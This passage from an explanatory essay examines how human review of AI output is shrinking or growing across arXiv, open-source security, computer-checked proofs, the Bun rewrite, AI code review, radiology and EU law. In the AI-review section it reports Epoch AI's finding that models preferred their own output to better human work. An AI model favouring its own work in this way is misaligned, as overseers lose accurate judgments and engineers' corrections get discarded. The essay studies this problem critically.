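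The 24% comes from curl, where VulnCheck says maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, with nine still undecided. Curl alone is a poor guide to other projects, especially because it is so thoroughly tested. The two rates also measure different things, since Anthropic's 94% includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Cornelißen could not check VulnCheck's figures, which rely on a LinkedIn post by Stenberg.

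Companies that scan their own code can fix flaws more easily. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its users fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The totals aren't directly comparable because the second covers only serious flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process. A business also knows how it uses the code and loses money if someone breaks in.

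### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have found a better way to deal with too much AI output, at least for proofs. They use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The proof has to be in the program's language. Writing it that way used to take people a very long time, but AI can now do much of the work.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. No referee could retrace all that work, but nobody had to, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend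 on how its author found it.

People still had to judge whether the computer had checked the right statement. A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether those assumptions describe the problem mathematicians had in mind. The outside force mattered here because the official prize problem allows one, but a result without one is more informative about how fluids behave on their own. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the version without the force too.

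The check also did not settle who deserved credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Mathematicians also have to decide which results matter. They have to work out what the results mean too, because a proof can be correct before anyone understands why the result is true.

The amount of human checking no longer grows with the length of the proof. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which may fill a few pages even if the proof fills thousands. An hour of checking becomes much more valuable on long tasks like this. arXiv can't reduce human checking this way for most of its papers, since no program can verify that an experiment took place or that its result is worth knowing.

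### Rewriting Bun with one supervisor

Tests can do something similar for software, though less reliably. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. An engineer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 97 hours to read one day's output, so careful reading can't have been the main safeguard. The existing tests could show whether the new version behaved like the old one, and the agents could use each failed test to correct their work.

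This method suits rewrites unusually well because the new program's output can be checked against the old one's. The billing company has nothing comparable to check a new refund policy against. Tests also cover only the cases someone thought to include, so passing all of them is weaker evidence than a checked proof. People still have to decide whether the rewrite is worth doing, whether the tests cover enough, and whether the new version is ready for users.

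Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so it had unusual access to agents and a reason to publicize a success. Companies whose AI rewrites failed have less reason to write about them. The case shows that one person can supervise a very large change when good tests exist, but not how often companies have such tests.

### Letting AI review AI's code

Where tests fall short, companies increasingly ask another AI system to review the code. When Anthropic launched a code review tool in March 2026, it said the share of its own code changes receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. A person still had to approve each change. Anthropic's security scanner for businesses suggests fixes, but SecurityWeek reports that a person has to approve those too before deployment.

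The rise from 16% to 54% suggests that human review was often thin before. It doesn't show how many more errors the company caught, since a comment can be substantive without being important. It is also unclear how the AI reviewer's comments affect human approval. An engineer who reads them may notice problems they would otherwise have missed, or may only check that the agent has dealt with each comment.

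*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about removing the human reviewer. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

An AI reviewer with this bias could be worse than one that only misses errors. Suppose an engineer improves an agent's refund change, and a reviewer built on the same model must choose between the two versions. If it picks the agent's, the company has paid for the engineer's judgment and then discarded it. Asking the same model for a second review wouldn't help much, because it would probably show the same bias.

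Epoch AI's tasks were mostly research and analysis, where quality depends partly on judgment, whereas a reviewer looking for a crash in code can often run it to check. The result is therefore stronger evidence against letting AI decide which of two refund policies is better than against letting it look for bugs. Using a reviewer from a different company might reduce the bias, just as Litvak's peer review systems caught more errors together because they missed different ones.

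### More AI and more radiologists

Radiology shows that demand for human review can grow for years after capable AI arrives. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at a record high.

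American consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same decade, so radiologists' real pay rose by about 9%. Their pay grew even though the profession was expected to disappear, but by much less than one would expect if AI had made each radiologist several times as valuable.

AI has probably not caused most of the demand either. An aging population needs more scans, and the number of training positions limits how quickly the profession can grow. If AI makes reading a scan cheaper, doctors may also order more, which would raise demand for every step that still needs a radiologist. We can't separate these causes using the pay and employment figures.

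Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a study Mousa cites, it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to work such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI did all the reading instantly, a radiologist who spent the same time per patient on everything else could handle at most 56% more patients. The radiologist experiments also found that showing doctors an AI's prediction doesn't necessarily make their diagnoses more accurate.

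Rules and insurance also keep the radiologist in place. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers have been reluctant to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would have to bear the malpractice risk itself, even if the AI were more accurate.

### What the law can require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agent that fixes refund code would probably fall outside these rules.

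The duty was to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A duty like this stops a company from removing the human reviewer, but doesn't determine how much attention each decision gets. If a bank has one employee approve 400 AI credit decisions in an eight-hour day, the employee has 72 seconds for each. The Act requires reviewers to have competence and support, which gives regulators grounds to object, but it sets no maximum caseload. If volume doubles, the bank can hire a second employee or cut the first one's time to 36 seconds per decision.

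In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green argues that a human reviewer's presence can then make matters worse by making a flawed system look acceptable. The organization can also blame the reviewer if something goes wrong, even if the reviewer had only 72 seconds to prevent it.

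Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. The bank could do this by planting errors among the 400 decisions and publishing how many the employee catches. This would cost money, but unlike a rule that only requires a human reviewer, it would show whether the employee is checking the decisions or just signing them.

European courts have also started to examine whether human sign-off is more than a formality. EU data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by machines. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automatic score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates.

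### How liability changes the choice

A company that is liable for harm has to pay for it but can choose how to prevent it. Whether liability improves review depends on what the company has to prove.

The billing company's agents get 2% of changes wrong, each error costs customers $5,000, and an engineer's time is worth $200 an hour. The company can skip review, have the engineer sign after a 90-second glance that catches nothing, or pay for a 12-minute check that catches 60% of errors. The table shows the company's average cost per change, including any compensation to customers.

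| When the company has to pay for errors | No review | 90-second signature | 12-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $5 | $40 |
| Always | $100 | $105 | $80 |
| Only if nobody signed | $100 | $5 | $40 |

As in the earlier liability example, the company skips review if it never pays for errors and buys a real check if it always pays for them. If an engineer's signature alone protects it from lawsuits, it buys only the signature, and customers are no safer than with no review. The signature would be less attractive to the company if a court asked how long the engineer had spent on the review or how many errors the engineer usually caught.

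From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the company was careless, so a reviewer's signature does little to protect the company. The rules cover injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer who got the wrong refund would have to rely on other laws.

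They may also help the maintainers in the Glasswing case. Volunteers who give their software away are generally exempt, but a company that sells a product containing that software can be liable for the software's defects. This gives the company a reason to pay someone to confirm and fix flaws in code it didn't write. But many companies depend on the same code, so each may hope another will pay.

### Where review shrank and where it grew

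The cases differ in who pays for a mistake and in what can check the work besides a person.

| Case | Who loses most from a bad item | What else can check it | What happened to human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Readers and other authors | Very little | Moderators' time stayed scarce, so arXiv capped submissions |
| Open-source security | Everyone who uses the software | Tests, in part | Anthropic paid for reviewers, but let some projects skip that check |
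| Businesses' own code | The business and its customers | Tests and AI review | A person still approves each fix |
| Mathematical proofs | The people who rely on the result | A proof assistant | People check the statement instead of every step |
| Bun | Its owner and its users | Tests | One engineer supervised the rewrite |
| Radiology | Patients, then hospitals and insurers | AI, but insurers resist relying on it alone | Training positions and pay rose |

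Institutions cut human checking most successfully where a machine could verify the work, as in mathematics and, to some extent, Bun. They also cut it where the burden fell on someone else, which is a much worse reason. The OSS Scanner shifts some of the burden this way, although maintainers agree to the extra work and get free scans in return.

The institutions that invested in human review had paid reviewers, growing demand, and money to lose from a mistake. Radiology has all three. arXiv also has growing demand, but it relies on volunteers and earns nothing from an extra paper, so more submissions don't bring in the money to check them. Glasswing falls in between, because Anthropic can pay outside firms but can't quickly find more people who know each project.

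These features tend to occur together, so six cases can't show which of them matters most. The cases also aren't a random sample. arXiv and Anthropic announced their shortages, and Sumner wrote about a rewrite that worked. A company that stopped reviewing its agents' work would have little reason to announce it, whether the agents were doing well or nobody had noticed their mistakes yet.
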